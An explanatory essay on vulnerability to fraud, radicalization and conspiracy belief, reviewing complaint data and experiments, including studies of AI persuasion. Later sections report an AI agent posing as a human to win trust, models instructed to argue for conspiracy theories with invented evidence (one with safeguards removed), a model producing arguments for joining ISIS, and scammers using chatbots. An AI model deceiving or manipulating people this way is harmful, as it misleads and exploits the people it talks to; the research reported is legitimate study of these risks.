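The main American figures come from complaints to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection agency. In those complaints, people of all ages reported losing a record $15.9 billion in 2025, up from $12.5 billion a year earlier, according to AARP (2026), an advocacy group for older Americans.

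Among people who file fraud complaints, the young are more likely than the old to have lost money. In FTC data cited in *Five Fraud Stats From 2025*, 51 percent of complaints from people aged 19 and under involved a loss, compared with 21 percent from people aged 80 and over. Shimpi's chart of the 2025 complaints from Illinois, in *Younger Illinoisans get scammed more often*, shows a similar gap, with 41.5 percent for the youngest group and 16.0 percent for the oldest.

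Older victims lose more, however. In Illinois, the median loss was $129 for the youngest group and $1,500 for the oldest. Nationally, it was $305 for people in their twenties (*Americans Under 30 Lost Nearly $500M to Scams in 2025*, 2026) and $2,000 for people aged 80 and over (Novak, *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting*, 2026).

These are percentages of people who complained, so they don't show that teenagers are more than twice as easy to fool. Novak notes that older people are more likely to report a scam that cost them nothing. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 teenagers and 50 of 1,000 people in their eighties lose money to scams, and that five victims in each group complain. If five teenagers and 19 older people who lost nothing also complain, the loss rates will be 50 percent and 21 percent, even though both groups fell for scams equally often.

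The size of a loss is also a poor measure of gullibility, because people with more money can lose more. Baby boomers hold about 51 percent of American wealth, and millennials hold about 11 percent.

Another limitation is that people do not have to give their age when they report fraud. Only about 46 percent of reports in 2025 included it, according to *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress* (Rijo, 2026). Of those that did, 469,597 came from people aged 60 and over. About 123,000 of them, or 26 percent, said they had lost money, for a total of just over $3 billion. Most victims never complain, so the FTC estimates that older adults' real losses were between $13.3 billion and $119.5 billion.

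Among older adults who reported a loss, the 6 percent who lost more than $100,000 accounted for 70 percent of the money. Inland News Today's *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025* (2026) puts their number at 6,769, up from 1,136 in 2020. Given the $3 billion total, that implies an average loss of around $310,000 each. Most reported losses are under $1,000, according to Money Talks News' *Scam Losses Topped $3 Billion for Americans 60 and Older* (2026).

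This fits the minority claim, but that claim also requires that someone could have identified these people beforehand. People who lose a fortune may differ from people who lose $500 mainly in having had more money, or in having met a more skillful scammer. The 70 percent figure is also uncertain because, according to the FTC, underreporting is poorly understood, "particularly when losses are high".

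### Different scams find different victims

Different groups are overrepresented among the victims of different kinds of fraud, so gullibility alone doesn't explain who gets scammed. Novak reports that people over 60 were 324 percent more likely than younger people to report losing money to a tech-support scam, in which someone pretends to fix a problem with the victim's computer. They were 48 percent more likely to report losing money to a romance scam, but less likely to report losing it to online shopping fraud. Some of this variation probably reflects exposure, since people who rarely shop online have few chances to pay a fake shop.

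Investment scams cost Americans more than any other kind. The FTC counted $5.7 billion in reported losses to them in 2024, and people over 60 alone reported losing $1.06 billion in 2025. A victim of investment fraud needs savings and some interest in investing, so these scams rarely affect the poor. *Consumer Fraud Losses Quintupled Since 2020, FTC Says* (PYMNTS) describes a PYMNTS Intelligence survey in which younger, affluent and college-educated consumers had the highest exposure to scams. Higher exposure doesn't show that education makes people easier to defraud, but it does mean that educated people need their defenses more often. The Aspen Institute (2025) likewise describes victims of all ages and income levels and varied educational backgrounds.

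In impostor scams, criminals pretend to be from a bank, a company or the government. Reported losses reached $3.5 billion in 2025, nearly three times the 2020 figure, according to the FTC (2026). The caller often warns that the victim's savings are in danger and must be moved. People who are careful with money have more reason to act on such a warning than careless people do, so prudence gives limited protection.

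Complaints cannot show whether victims were mentally healthy before the scammer contacted them. To find out, researchers would have to measure people's mental health first and then expose all of them to the same scam.

### A scam sent to 644 older adults

In *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams*, Yu, Mottola and colleagues (2023) ran a simulated scam on participants in a long-running study of aging in the Chicago area, which gave them a clinical and cognitive examination every year. The participants had an average age of 86 and an average of 16 years of education. In late 2021, the researchers contacted them as the "US Retirement Protection Task Force", an agency that does not exist, without telling them it was an experiment. They used letters, emails and phone calls to warn participants of unusual activity on their retirement benefits file and ask them to confirm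 their details.

Two-thirds of the participants never answered the phone or called back. Of the 203 who spoke to the supposed official, 97 were skeptical and gave no personal information. The other 106 went along with the call, and nearly three-quarters of them provided personal information. Those 106 people were 16.4 percent of all participants, but 52 percent of those who spoke to the caller.

The published counts also show how much dementia mattered:

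| Response | No dementia (562 people) | Dementia (82 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Never spoke to the caller | 378 (67%) | 63 (77%) |
| Spoke, but was skeptical | 93 (17%) | 4 (5%) |
| Went along | 91 (16%) | 15 (18%) |

People with dementia were much easier to deceive once they were on the phone. Fifteen out of 19 went along, or 79 percent, compared with 49 percent of people without dementia. But they spoke to the caller less often, so the overall share who went along was nearly the same in both groups. People without dementia made up 86 percent of those who went along. Dementia is one of the clearest lasting vulnerabilities, but protecting everyone who had it would have left most of the people at risk unprotected.

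Yu and colleagues also found that those who went along scored 0.31 points worse than the skeptics on a seven-point scale of scam awareness and 7 percentage points lower on financial literacy. The skeptics had the best cognitive scores, although the clearest difference was between them and the people who never spoke to the caller. When the researchers excluded participants with dementia, only scam awareness still distinguished the groups.

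Loneliness, depressive symptoms, psychological well-being, general trust, social network size and education did not predict who went along. The people who went along had slightly more schooling than the skeptics (16.4 years against 15.7), but the difference could easily be due to chance. With about 100 people in each of these two groups, the study could have missed modest effects but should have detected a large one. Even scam awareness predicted individual behavior only weakly, since the groups differed by 0.31 points, or about 0.4 standard deviations, and their scores overlapped heavily.

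The experiment may understate what a real criminal could achieve, because the caller did not apply the pressure that most fraudsters use, and a real agency's name would have been more convincing than an invented one. But nobody lost any money, and the researchers counted people as going along even if they only confirmed that they had not changed their account. Someone who does that has trusted a stranger too readily, but may still refuse a request for $50,000. The participants were also much older than most adults. The analysis did not include diagnoses of mental disorders other than dementia, so "no dementia" only approximates "healthy".

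Not picking up the phone doesn't show resistance to manipulation, just as walking past the Unification Church's recruiters didn't. Written messages were far less effective than conversation in this experiment. Only eight of the 143 people who opened an email from the fake agency clicked the link. People who answer calls from strangers may be unusually trusting, so the gap does not isolate the effect of conversation, but it does suggest why fraudsters pay people to talk to their targets.

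### Lasting weakness and bad moments

*Mild Cognitive Decline Is a Risk Factor for Scam Vulnerability* provides weaker evidence than its title suggests that cognitive decline short of dementia explains many of the remaining victims. On a six-item scale of scam vulnerability, older adults with cognitive decline scored no higher on average than those without it. Among those with decline, people with better cognitive function were more vulnerable. Yu and colleagues suggest that a person needs a certain level of cognitive ability to respond to any offer, honest or fraudulent, which would fit the results of both studies. The risk may therefore be highest for people who can still follow a scammer's story and manage their own bank account but have lost some of their ability to question what they hear.

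Temporary vulnerabilities are harder to study because they may have passed by the time anyone measures them. Time pressure is the easiest to see in victims' accounts. The FTC (2025) describes an older adult who received an email in May 2024 that appeared to come from the FTC. The email led to a phone call in which the caller told the victim to wire $75,000. The victim did so but quickly realized it was a fraud and contacted the real agency, and the receiving bank froze all the money. A person with a lasting inability to judge such situations would probably not have recognized the fraud so quickly. According to PYMNTS, nearly two-thirds of scam victims send money within 24 hours. A deadline works partly by keeping people from talking to someone who is not under the same pressure.

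Loneliness probably matters more in some scams than in others. It made no detectable difference in Yu and colleagues' experiment, but that experiment used a short call about a benefits file, which offers a lonely person very little of the companionship that a romance scam does. Novak describes a Michigan woman in her seventies who lost $175,000 to someone impersonating the actor Johnny Depp. The scammers told her to keep the payments secret from her family, which cut her off from the people most likely to recognize the scam. High-control groups similarly keep their members from sharing doubts.

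Bereavement could have a similar effect, since it can take away both a companion and the person who checked the household's finances, but Yu and colleagues did not measure it.

### An AI in the scammer's place

The most direct comparison of AI with people in this kind of work concerns romance-baiting, a scam that combines a fake relationship with a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) divides the scam into three stages. In the "hook", scammers contact many strangers and select the most promising. In the "line", they build a friendship or romance by text message over weeks or months. In the "sinker", they persuade the victim to put money into a fraudulent cryptocurrency platform, then demand more until the victim runs out of money or gives up.

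The researchers interviewed 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia. Most were low-level workers, and criminal syndicates had trafficked many of them and forced them to take part. In one operation of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87 percent of the staff worked on the first two stages of the scam. They mostly followed scripts and sent messages, which language models can also do.

Gressel and colleagues simulated the second stage to find out whether an AI could build the necessary trust. They recruited volunteers, mostly from a university community, for what they described as a study of how people form relationships online. Each participant texted with two partners for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. One partner was a person and the other was an AI agent posing as one. Both had similar instructions and personas and kept the conversation platonic. On the last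 day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app.

Participants trusted the AI more than human partners overall (p = 0.007). The AI did best on emotional trust and the feeling of connection. Its advantages in reliability and in a separate measure of online trust were not statistically significant. When the partners made their requests, 46 percent of participants installed the AI's app and 18 percent installed the human's.

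Only 22 people completed the study, so these percentages represent about ten people and four people. The same participants received both requests, so the evidence could be stronger or weaker than it would be from two separate groups of that size, depending on how the choices overlapped. If all four people who complied with the human also complied with the AI, a standard exact test gives a p-value of 0.03. If none of them did, it gives 0.18, which is not statistically significant by the usual standard.

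The requests also differed. The human partner recommended a puzzle app and the AI recommended a productivity app, each with its own pretext, so some participants may simply have preferred the productivity app. Another ten people enrolled but withdrew, citing a lack of time or interest. If people who found the AI tiresome were more likely to leave, the results from those who stayed would overstate its trustworthiness.

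It is hard to draw conclusions about fraud from such a harmless request. Installing an app that a new friend recommends is reasonable and costs nothing. Other experimenters, by contrast, have used AI to steer people's choices in simulated investments. Gressel and colleagues also did not test how many people would have installed the app for a polite stranger on the first day. The 46 percent figure therefore shows, at most, how many people would have taken a first step, not how many would have sent money. Real romance-baiting also begins with steps that seem safe, such as a small investment that the victim can withdraw.

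The human partners were recruited from a university, had six hours of training, and took part as a normal duty of their jobs. A worker in a scam compound may have months of practice and may face violence for missing a quota. The experiment therefore shows that AI could outperform briefly trained amateurs for a week, but not that it is a superhuman persuader in romance fraud.

The participants don't match the stereotype of a scam victim. Most had a university degree, and the researchers screened out people in severe distress, although they did not test for mental disorders in general. A sample of 22 is far too small to show whether personality or mental health affected who complied, but it is enough to show that an AI can win the trust of some educated adults who were not in obvious distress.

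Attention seems to have mattered more than clever argument. Participants sent between 70 and 80 percent of their messages to the AI, and one described it as a very good listener who made them feel "heard and understood". Some wondered whether they were talking to a machine, but nearly all of them accepted an ordinary excuse and carried on. After the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one, though most had not seriously considered the possibility before. Scam victims often say they too saw the warning signs only afterwards.

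Vigilance helps little at this stage, because a friendly conversation contains few claims that anyone could check. Gressel and colleagues found that automated filters have the same difficulty. They ran 250 simulated romance-baiting conversations through three commercial content filters, which flagged only a few, and those for innocent remarks. The deception was about who was speaking and why, which does not appear in any one message.

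### AI fraud outside the laboratory

Criminals were already using AI when the experiment took place. All 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed from late 2024 onwards said their operations used ChatGPT every day. Workers used it to translate messages, improve their style and draft replies. The same abilities make it harder to recognize phishing, deceptive messages meant to get people to click a link or reveal information, by its clumsy language. They also let workers approach victims in languages they don't speak.

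None of the insiders described a scam run entirely by AI. The main obstacle was that forced labor was still cheaper than paying for the models. Syndicates also left the final stage to their most experienced people, since a mistake there could waste weeks of work. AI had mainly made human scammers more productive, which is a different threat from the autonomous agent in the experiment.

Estimates of losses from AI-enabled fraud are rough. The Consumer Federation of America (2026), an advocacy group, puts them at $6.3 billion in 2025, based on complaints to the FBI and adjusted for underreporting. Victims often cannot tell whether the person writing to them used a chatbot, so any such count will miss cases. Novak points out that the FTC's latest report on older adults contains no data on AI scams. These sources don't show whether AI reaches a different kind of victim or only more of the same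 kind.

AI-run scams may reach a different kind of victim. The insiders explained that human scammers choose their victims carefully because building trust takes so much labor. They look for people who have money and seem lonely, eager for contact and slow to doubt, and they drop anyone who replies rarely or keeps asking questions. So if most victims of romance-baiting turn out to be lonely, that may partly be because scammers choose lonely people. AI can carry on a conversation with almost no human labor, which gives a scammer much less reason to give up on a skeptical person with a modest income and a full social life.

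## Radicalization and conspiracy belief

Radicalization is the process of coming to accept violence for a cause and, in a few cases, to commit it. Unlike most fraud victims, who would walk away if they knew the truth, people who join a violent movement usually know that it is violent. The belief that healthy minds resist manipulation seems plausible here, because killing strangers looks like something only a disturbed person could agree to.

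Terrorists' mental health is only indirect evidence about manipulation, because some people take up arms without being misled, over a real grievance or to join a brother. But if recruiters could win over only people with a mental disorder, disorders should be much more common among terrorists than among everyone else.

### The search for a terrorist personality

Between 1970 and 1990, several commentators argued that an underlying mental disorder, such as a personality disorder, drove terrorists to violence. Sarma, Carthy and Cox (2022), in *Mental disorder, psychological problems and terrorist behaviour*, recount how study after study failed to support this. Many researchers became convinced that members of the Provisional IRA in Northern Ireland and of the Basque separatist group ETA were no different from the general population in mental health. Researchers eventually abandoned the idea,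 which some came to see as unfair to the terrorists, and began to study how people become involved in terrorism rather than what sort of person does.

Terrorism varies so much that a single terrorist personality was never very likely. Sarma and colleagues cite a count of 33 different ideologies among 176 terrorist organizations, which also differed widely in size, structure and deadliness.

Sarma and colleagues combined 56 papers on mental health problems among terrorists, covering 73 samples and 13,648 people. In the 18 samples with information on lifetime diagnoses, 17.4 percent of terrorists had been diagnosed with a mental disorder at some point (95% confidence interval 11.1 to 26.3 percent). The reviewers compared this with a benchmark of 29 percent for the general population. Looser definitions gave higher figures, with 23.2 percent in studies of suspected disorders and 28.5 percent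 in studies of any psychological problem.

The evidence does not show that terrorists are healthier than other people. Many of the studies relied on press and court reports, which may leave out a disorder that seemed irrelevant to the case. Sarma and colleagues rated every study at high risk of bias. Definitions also vary widely. CREST, a British center for research on security threats, notes that some researchers settle for signs of "mental disturbance" or "psychological distress" because disorders are hard to observe accurately. These differences help explain why Gill, Clemmow and colleagues, in *Systematic Review of Mental Health Problems and Violent Extremism*, found rates from 0 to 57 percent across 28 samples.

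Timing also matters, because years in hiding or in prison could cause a disorder. Ten of the studies recorded difficulties that appeared before people became involved in terrorism, or at least before the authorities detected their involvement. The combined rate was 27.8 percent, including undiagnosed problems. Another nine studies compared terrorists with other groups, with conflicting results. The odds of a mental health difficulty were about a third lower among terrorists in one study and three times as high in another. The comparison groups differed too much for Sarma and colleagues to average these results.

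Unless these studies missed most of the mental illness among terrorists, they rule out the popular belief that nearly all terrorists are mentally ill. A modest link between mental disorder and terrorism is still possible.

### Lone attackers and group members

The debate revived when researchers began to study different types of terrorists separately. Emily Corner, Paul Gill and colleagues criticized earlier work for treating terrorists as one population. In 2015, Corner and Gill compared 119 lone attackers with a matched sample of group members and found that the odds of mental illness were about 13 times as high among the lone attackers.

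Despite that ratio, most lone attackers in a European sample cited by Sarma and colleagues showed no sign of mental illness. In all, 37 percent showed some indication of it, and 25 percent had a clinical diagnosis, slightly below the 29 percent benchmark. According to a Dutch summary of the review on prohic.nl, rates among lone attackers were considerably higher than among other terrorists but broadly in line with the general population. Much of the contrast seems to come from unusually low rates among group members.

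One likely reason mental illness is reported more often among lone attackers than among group members is that groups choose whom to accept. An unstable member endangers everyone else in a secret organization, so a careful recruiter turns such people away, and those who still want to attack have to do it alone. Isolation may also contribute directly, and Corner and Gill have described how it and other stresses could combine with a disorder and lead to violence. Reporting could exaggerate the difference, because journalists may look harder for illness in someone who acted alone.

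Human recruiters persuade group members in person, and group members have the lower rate of mental disorder. If recruiters succeeded mainly by finding people who were mentally ill, group members would have the higher rate. Most converts to the Unification Church also had no known disorder.

### Radical opinion and radical action

The psychologists Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko distinguish radicalization of opinion from radicalization of action, and picture each as a pyramid that narrows towards the top. The opinion pyramid rises from people who sympathize with a violent cause, through those who justify its violence, to the few who feel a personal moral duty to take part. The action pyramid rises from legal activism through illegal political acts to terrorism. Everyone has a position on both pyramids, and McCauley and Moskalenko do not assume that moving up one leads to moving up the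 other.

*Cognitive and behavioral radicalization* (Wolfowicz, Litmanovitz and colleagues, 2021) reports that fewer than 1 percent of people with radical opinions ever commit radical violence. The three claims about healthy minds can therefore be true of opinions but false of actions, or the reverse. If propaganda led many healthy adults to excuse a bombing, the immunity claim would be false for opinions. The minority claim could still be true of violence if the few who acted already shared a trait that set them apart.

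Wolfowicz and colleagues combined 127 studies of radical attitudes, intentions and behavior in democratic countries to find which traits are associated with radicalization. Psychological traits and the ordinary risk factors for crime had the strongest relationships with it. Age, sex, income and education mostly had the weakest, although researchers study them most often. The evidence on poverty and education was contradictory. Some studies found many poor people among terrorists, while others found that many terrorists came from the middle class and that university students were more likely than others to support terrorism.

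For radical intentions, meaning a willingness to use violence for a cause, Bélanger, Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *An international tournament of risk factors for radical intentions*, list the twelve largest correlations from that review. A correlation of 0 means that two things are unrelated, and 1 means that one predicts the other perfectly. The top four were

- identity fusion, a feeling of oneness with a group (0.52);
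- obsessive passion, a rigid commitment in which the cause controls the person (0.50);
- radical attitudes (0.48);
- negative affect, or unpleasant emotion (0.47).

None of the twelve predictors is a psychiatric diagnosis. Even the strongest leaves about 73 percent of the variation in radical intentions unexplained (1 − 0.52²). Some are so close to the outcome that they predict it almost by definition, as when people who already approve of political violence are more willing to use it.

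Because these traits overlap, Bélanger and colleagues measured all twelve together in 10,407 people from 40 countries. Three were still consistently linked to radical intentions after the researchers controlled for the others: obsessive passion, a sense that one's group suffers discrimination, and moral neutralization, which means finding reasons why violence would be acceptable in a particular case. Among 80 jailed jihadists in Spain, the link with perceived discrimination was weaker and less certain, but the other two links remained.

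In most countries, the survey asked respondents about fighting for the governing political party, which limits how far its results apply to terrorism. A Danish voter who is slightly less opposed than others to violence on behalf of the Social Democrats is still far from joining a terrorist cell. The researchers also measured everything at one time, so they cannot tell whether people justify violence before or after they become willing to use it.

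Suppose, however, that someone did find a strong risk factor for violence. Imagine 100,000 people with radical opinions, of whom 900, or 0.9 percent, will eventually commit violence. That rate is close to the upper limit that Wolfowicz and colleagues give. If 20,000 of the 100,000 have a trait that makes violence five times as likely, 500 of them will become violent (2.5 percent), compared with 400 of the other 80,000 (0.5 percent). The remaining 19,500 people with the trait will never attack anybody, and police who watched only people with the trait would still miss 400 of the 900 attackers.

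The trait predicts violence poorly because violence is rare, not because the trait is a weak risk factor. This rarity also explains why attackers' life stories can mislead. After an attack, reporters may well discover that the attacker had the trait, and it will seem to explain the attack, but they will not interview the 19,500 others who have it. The minority claim requires an *identifiable* minority, and nobody has found a trait that identifies one for political violence.

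### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Researchers cannot ethically assign people at random to a terrorist recruiter. The closest experiments with AI are about conspiracy theories, which explain events as secret plots by powerful people. These experiments concern the opinion pyramid, and most of the theories are unrelated to violence.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that people who hold conspiracy beliefs had rarely heard good enough counterarguments. A believer often knows far more about the supposed evidence than a skeptical friend does, and each believer relies on different evidence. Many psychologists had instead thought that facts could do little against these beliefs, because people hold them to satisfy a need for control, certainty or uniqueness.

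American participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. The language model GPT-4 Turbo condensed each description into one statement, and participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be true. Some participants, chosen at random, then exchanged three rounds of messages with the model, which had instructions to change their minds by responding to the evidence they had given. A control group talked with it about an unrelated topic. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI, and the conversations lasted 8.4 minutes on average.

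Belief fell more in the treatment group than in the control group, by 16.8 points in the first study and 12.3 points in the second. Belief fell by about 20 percent from its starting level. In the first study, 27.4 percent of the treated believers dropped below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4 percent of the controls. The researchers contacted these participants again after ten days and after two months and found no significant return to the old belief.

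*Science* later issued an expression of concern about the paper. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan explains that the authors had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a programming error had added extra rows to the public dataset. According to the authors, the corrected analysis matches the original in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. In the data that Costello, Pennycook and Rand released in September 2026, the main analyses include 2,044 believers instead of 2,190 and still show the 20 percent reduction and its persistence after two months. The point estimates above come from the original version, so the corrected values may differ slightly.

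The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had independently reproduced the main finding in two experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

The effect varied between people but appeared in every group in the original analysis. It was smaller, at 5.8 points, among people who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world, and larger among people who trusted AI and institutions more. The researchers did not report any measure of mental health.

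These results support Mercier's picture of people as open to sound arguments. According to a study published by the ADL, an American organization that fights antisemitism, the effect comes mainly from the facts the model supplies, and persists when people think they are talking to an expert instead of an AI. But if people can't check those facts during the conversation, invented ones could also change their minds.

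### Talking people into them

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, which reports four studies with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated its truth between 25 and 75 on the same scale. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a chatbot that argued either for or against the theory. In three of the studies, the researchers allowed the chatbot to invent evidence, so the arguments for the theory were often manipulation in the strict sense.

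The first study used a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had removed. After conversations that typically lasted about five minutes, belief rose by 13.7 points among people who heard the case for their theory and fell by 12.1 points among those who heard the case against it. One participant's belief that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behavior rose from 49 to 99. The second study used the ordinary GPT-4o, but its safeguards made little difference, and belief rose by 11.9 points.

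The study had no control group without persuasion, so these figures compare people's ratings before and after the conversation. Asking people twice probably had little effect, because the control groups' ratings barely changed in the 2024 experiments. Asking twice also cannot explain why the two groups' ratings moved in opposite directions.

People's vigilance towards the source did not protect them much. In the first study, participants rated the chatbot that argued for the conspiracy as no more biased than the other one and thought its arguments were stronger. Checking individual facts would have helped only partly, because most of GPT-4o's claims in favor of the theories were accurate. It misled people by leaving out context or placing true facts side by side to suggest a false conclusion.

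In the third study, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. In about 15 percent of conversations, it refused to argue for the conspiracy or ended up arguing against it. When it did argue for the conspiracy, it still increased belief, but by about a third less than in the second study.

The fourth study used newer models from four companies, again with permission to invent evidence:

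| Model | Tried to argue for the theory | False claims | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23.2 points |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +20.9 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16.1 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | −14.0 points |

GPT-5.2 usually ignored the instruction and argued against the conspiracy. Claude, Grok and Gemini moved people at least as far as GPT-4o had. Claude had the largest effect even though its proportion of false claims was about half that of Grok and Gemini, so more lying did not produce more persuasion. The differences in effect between these three models are fairly small, though, and their margins of error overlap. The researchers did not test a human persuader, so the study does not show that any of the models was better than humans at spreading conspiracy theories.

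We don't know how long the new beliefs would have lasted, because Costello and colleagues, for ethical reasons, corrected everyone they had misled before the participants left the study. These participants first read that the AI might have used false information, then talked to another chatbot that rebutted the false claims one by one. In the first study, belief fell by 17.7 points, to below its starting level. Belief changes in the 2024 experiments persisted for two months, but that doesn't show that the new beliefs here would have lasted as long, because the 2024 participants had heard mainly accurate arguments that they were less likely to see contradicted later.

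The success of the correction is good news, but participants learned right away that the chatbot had deceived them, which a real manipulator would try to prevent. Participants may also have moved towards whatever they had heard last, which would explain why their belief ended up lower than it began.

Costello and colleagues pooled the four studies to find out who was easiest to persuade. They estimated the gap in belief between people who heard the case for a theory and people who heard the case against it. The gap was 17.5 points in the least persuadable quarter of participants and 39.1 points in the most persuadable quarter. People who trusted AI were easier to persuade, while frequent AI users and more educated people were harder to persuade, though the difference for education was small. Age, race, religiosity and political views made no reliable difference.

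The researchers did not screen participants for disorders or include mental health among the predictors they reported. Even so, many people with no disorder probably changed their belief, unless the sample was much less healthy than the public. If 29 percent of participants had had a disorder at some time, as in Sarma and colleagues' benchmark, and only their belief changed, it would have had to rise by 47 points on average to produce the overall rise of 13.7 points. But in the first study, belief shifted by 40 points or more in only 8 percent of the people who heard the case for their theory.

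This is fairly strong evidence that the immunity claim is wrong about opinions. But the people studied were already undecided, and being wrong on these questions would have had no consequences for most of them. Committed skeptics might have moved less, and people are more vigilant when something is at stake.

In part of the fourth study, participants wrote a hypothetical social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it publicly. When the chatbot argued against the theory, the share of people willing to publish a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points. When Claude or Grok argued for the theory, that share rose by fewer than 9 points, and neither increase was statistically significant by the usual standard, even though these models had changed private belief about as much in one direction as in the other. Costello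 and colleagues suggest that people are more careful when their reputation depends on being right.

### From a changed opinion to violence

Changing someone's opinion is very different from recruiting them to violence. A participant who moves from 50 to 64 on whether the CIA killed President Kennedy has not joined a group, given anything up or hurt anyone. A violent movement has to get a recruit to accept risks, keep secrets and overcome a strong reluctance to harm people, which usually takes much longer than a few minutes. No experiment has tested whether AI can recruit people to violence, and no one should run such an experiment.

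Researchers can at least test whether AI models are willing to attempt harmful persuasion. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, asked models to persuade a simulated user of harmful ideas. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced empathetic and coercive arguments for joining the jihadist group ISIS. Google began working on the problem after the researchers reported it, and the rate at which a later version was willing to argue for the most extreme ideas was more than 50 percentage points lower. Because the users were simulated, the test cannot show whether these arguments would have persuaded a real person. The paper came out in August 2025, and the models have changed since then.

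In 2026, extremists' use of AI was well documented, but mostly for tasks other than radicalization. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) reports that the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram has made AI part of its combat and daily operations. *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors* (Czerwinsky and Macdonald, 2026) describes AI as increasingly embedded in terrorism and violent extremism. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that three in five AI models failed Tech Against Terrorism's terrorism safety test.

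Subrahmanian (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, considers AI more likely to lower the barriers to propaganda, recruitment, disinformation and planning than to transform terrorism suddenly. Propaganda and recruitment depend on changing minds, whereas people planning an attack have already made up theirs. In late August 2026, Montreal police arrested a teenager whom they suspected of planning a school attack out of extremist beliefs. They alleged that he used AI "in the potential planning of an attack", as quoted by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in *“Tell me how to make a bomb”*. The allegation leaves open whether a chatbot helped form his beliefs.

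## AI against champion debaters and professional fundraisers

The romance-baiting and conspiracy experiments showed that a chatbot can win people's trust and change their beliefs, but neither compared it with people who persuade for a living. The human-limits claim makes that comparison important. People's experience with campaigners is a fair guide to how well they will resist AI if it is only as persuasive as a good campaigner, but a poorer guide if AI is clearly better.

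### When AI and people were evenly matched

Early comparisons mostly found language models and humans about equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants, found in a search that ended in May 2025. On average, language models and humans differed by 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. The results varied far more than chance would explain, with language models more persuasive in some comparisons and humans in others.

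In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write political messages in the voice of American party supporters and tested them on 4,955 people. The messages were about as persuasive as those of human persuasion experts, and more persuasive on some issues.

Conversation gave AI more of an advantage. EPFL's *AI’s new power of persuasion* describes an experiment in which people debated either GPT-4 or another person. When GPT-4 had their personal information, their odds of moving towards its view were 81.7 percent higher than when they debated a human. Because this figure compares odds rather than probabilities, if 30 percent of people moved towards a human opponent, about 44 percent would move towards GPT-4. When GPT-4 lacked that information, its lead was much smaller.

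In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money for getting them to choose an assigned answer, which was sometimes false. Quiz takers chose the assigned answer 67.5 percent of the time when the persuader was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 59.9 percent of the time when it was a human. Claude became less persuasive over the course of the quiz, but the humans did not.

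These studies are now mainly of historical interest. Seven of the 12 comparisons in the meta-analysis used a single written message rather than a conversation, and five used models from the GPT-3 generation. The human opponents were often ordinary crowd workers, who are paid to do small online tasks. AI's speed also gives it little advantage when a person has plenty of time to write one message.

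### How the contest worked

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested newer models against much stronger human opponents. The paper first appeared in June 2026, and a November revision added a follow-up survey. Across four experiments, 6,923 adults had 18,978 conversations. The researchers recruited them through Prolific, an online platform for paid research, and paid them about £12 an hour.

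In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100. Each proposal mentioned a drawback, such as keeping the monarchy "even if it costs taxpayers" or allowing more immigrants even if that strains public services. Software then randomly assigned each participant to an AI persuader, a human persuader who was online at the time, or a control chatbot, ChatGPT-4o, which discussed a neutral topic. Participants exchanged typed messages with their partner for two to ten turns, typically for about 14 minutes, then rated the proposal again. Nobody told them whether their partner was human.

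Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting to prevent human persuaders from using AI-written text. They also stopped the persuaders from typing while waiting for a reply. These rules made it a fair test of unaided humans, but the researchers acknowledge that persuaders might have been faster if they could have pasted in prepared answers.

The first human group was 132 ordinary people who had no preparation, and the best tenth received a £10 bonus. The second group came from a four-round tournament, held over three weeks, in which 1,154 crowd workers tried to persuade strangers. The researchers invited roughly the best tenth to face the AI.

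The third group consisted of 56 elite debaters. Each had reached at least the semifinals of a major international tournament, and they included four world champions and 11 continental champions. The debaters voted on which proposals they expected to argue most persuasively, and all the other persuaders had to use the same ones. The debaters also got about eight hours of paid research time. The last group was 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. They earned £140 an hour and received the proposals a week in advance.

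All groups except the ordinary people competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Tournament winners and debaters also had a good reason to try hard in every conversation, because each one paid £15 multiplied by their effectiveness relative to the AI. Someone half as persuasive as the AI would earn £7.50.

### AI beat every group

The table shows how far each group moved opinions compared with the control chat, and how much further AI moved them.

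| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

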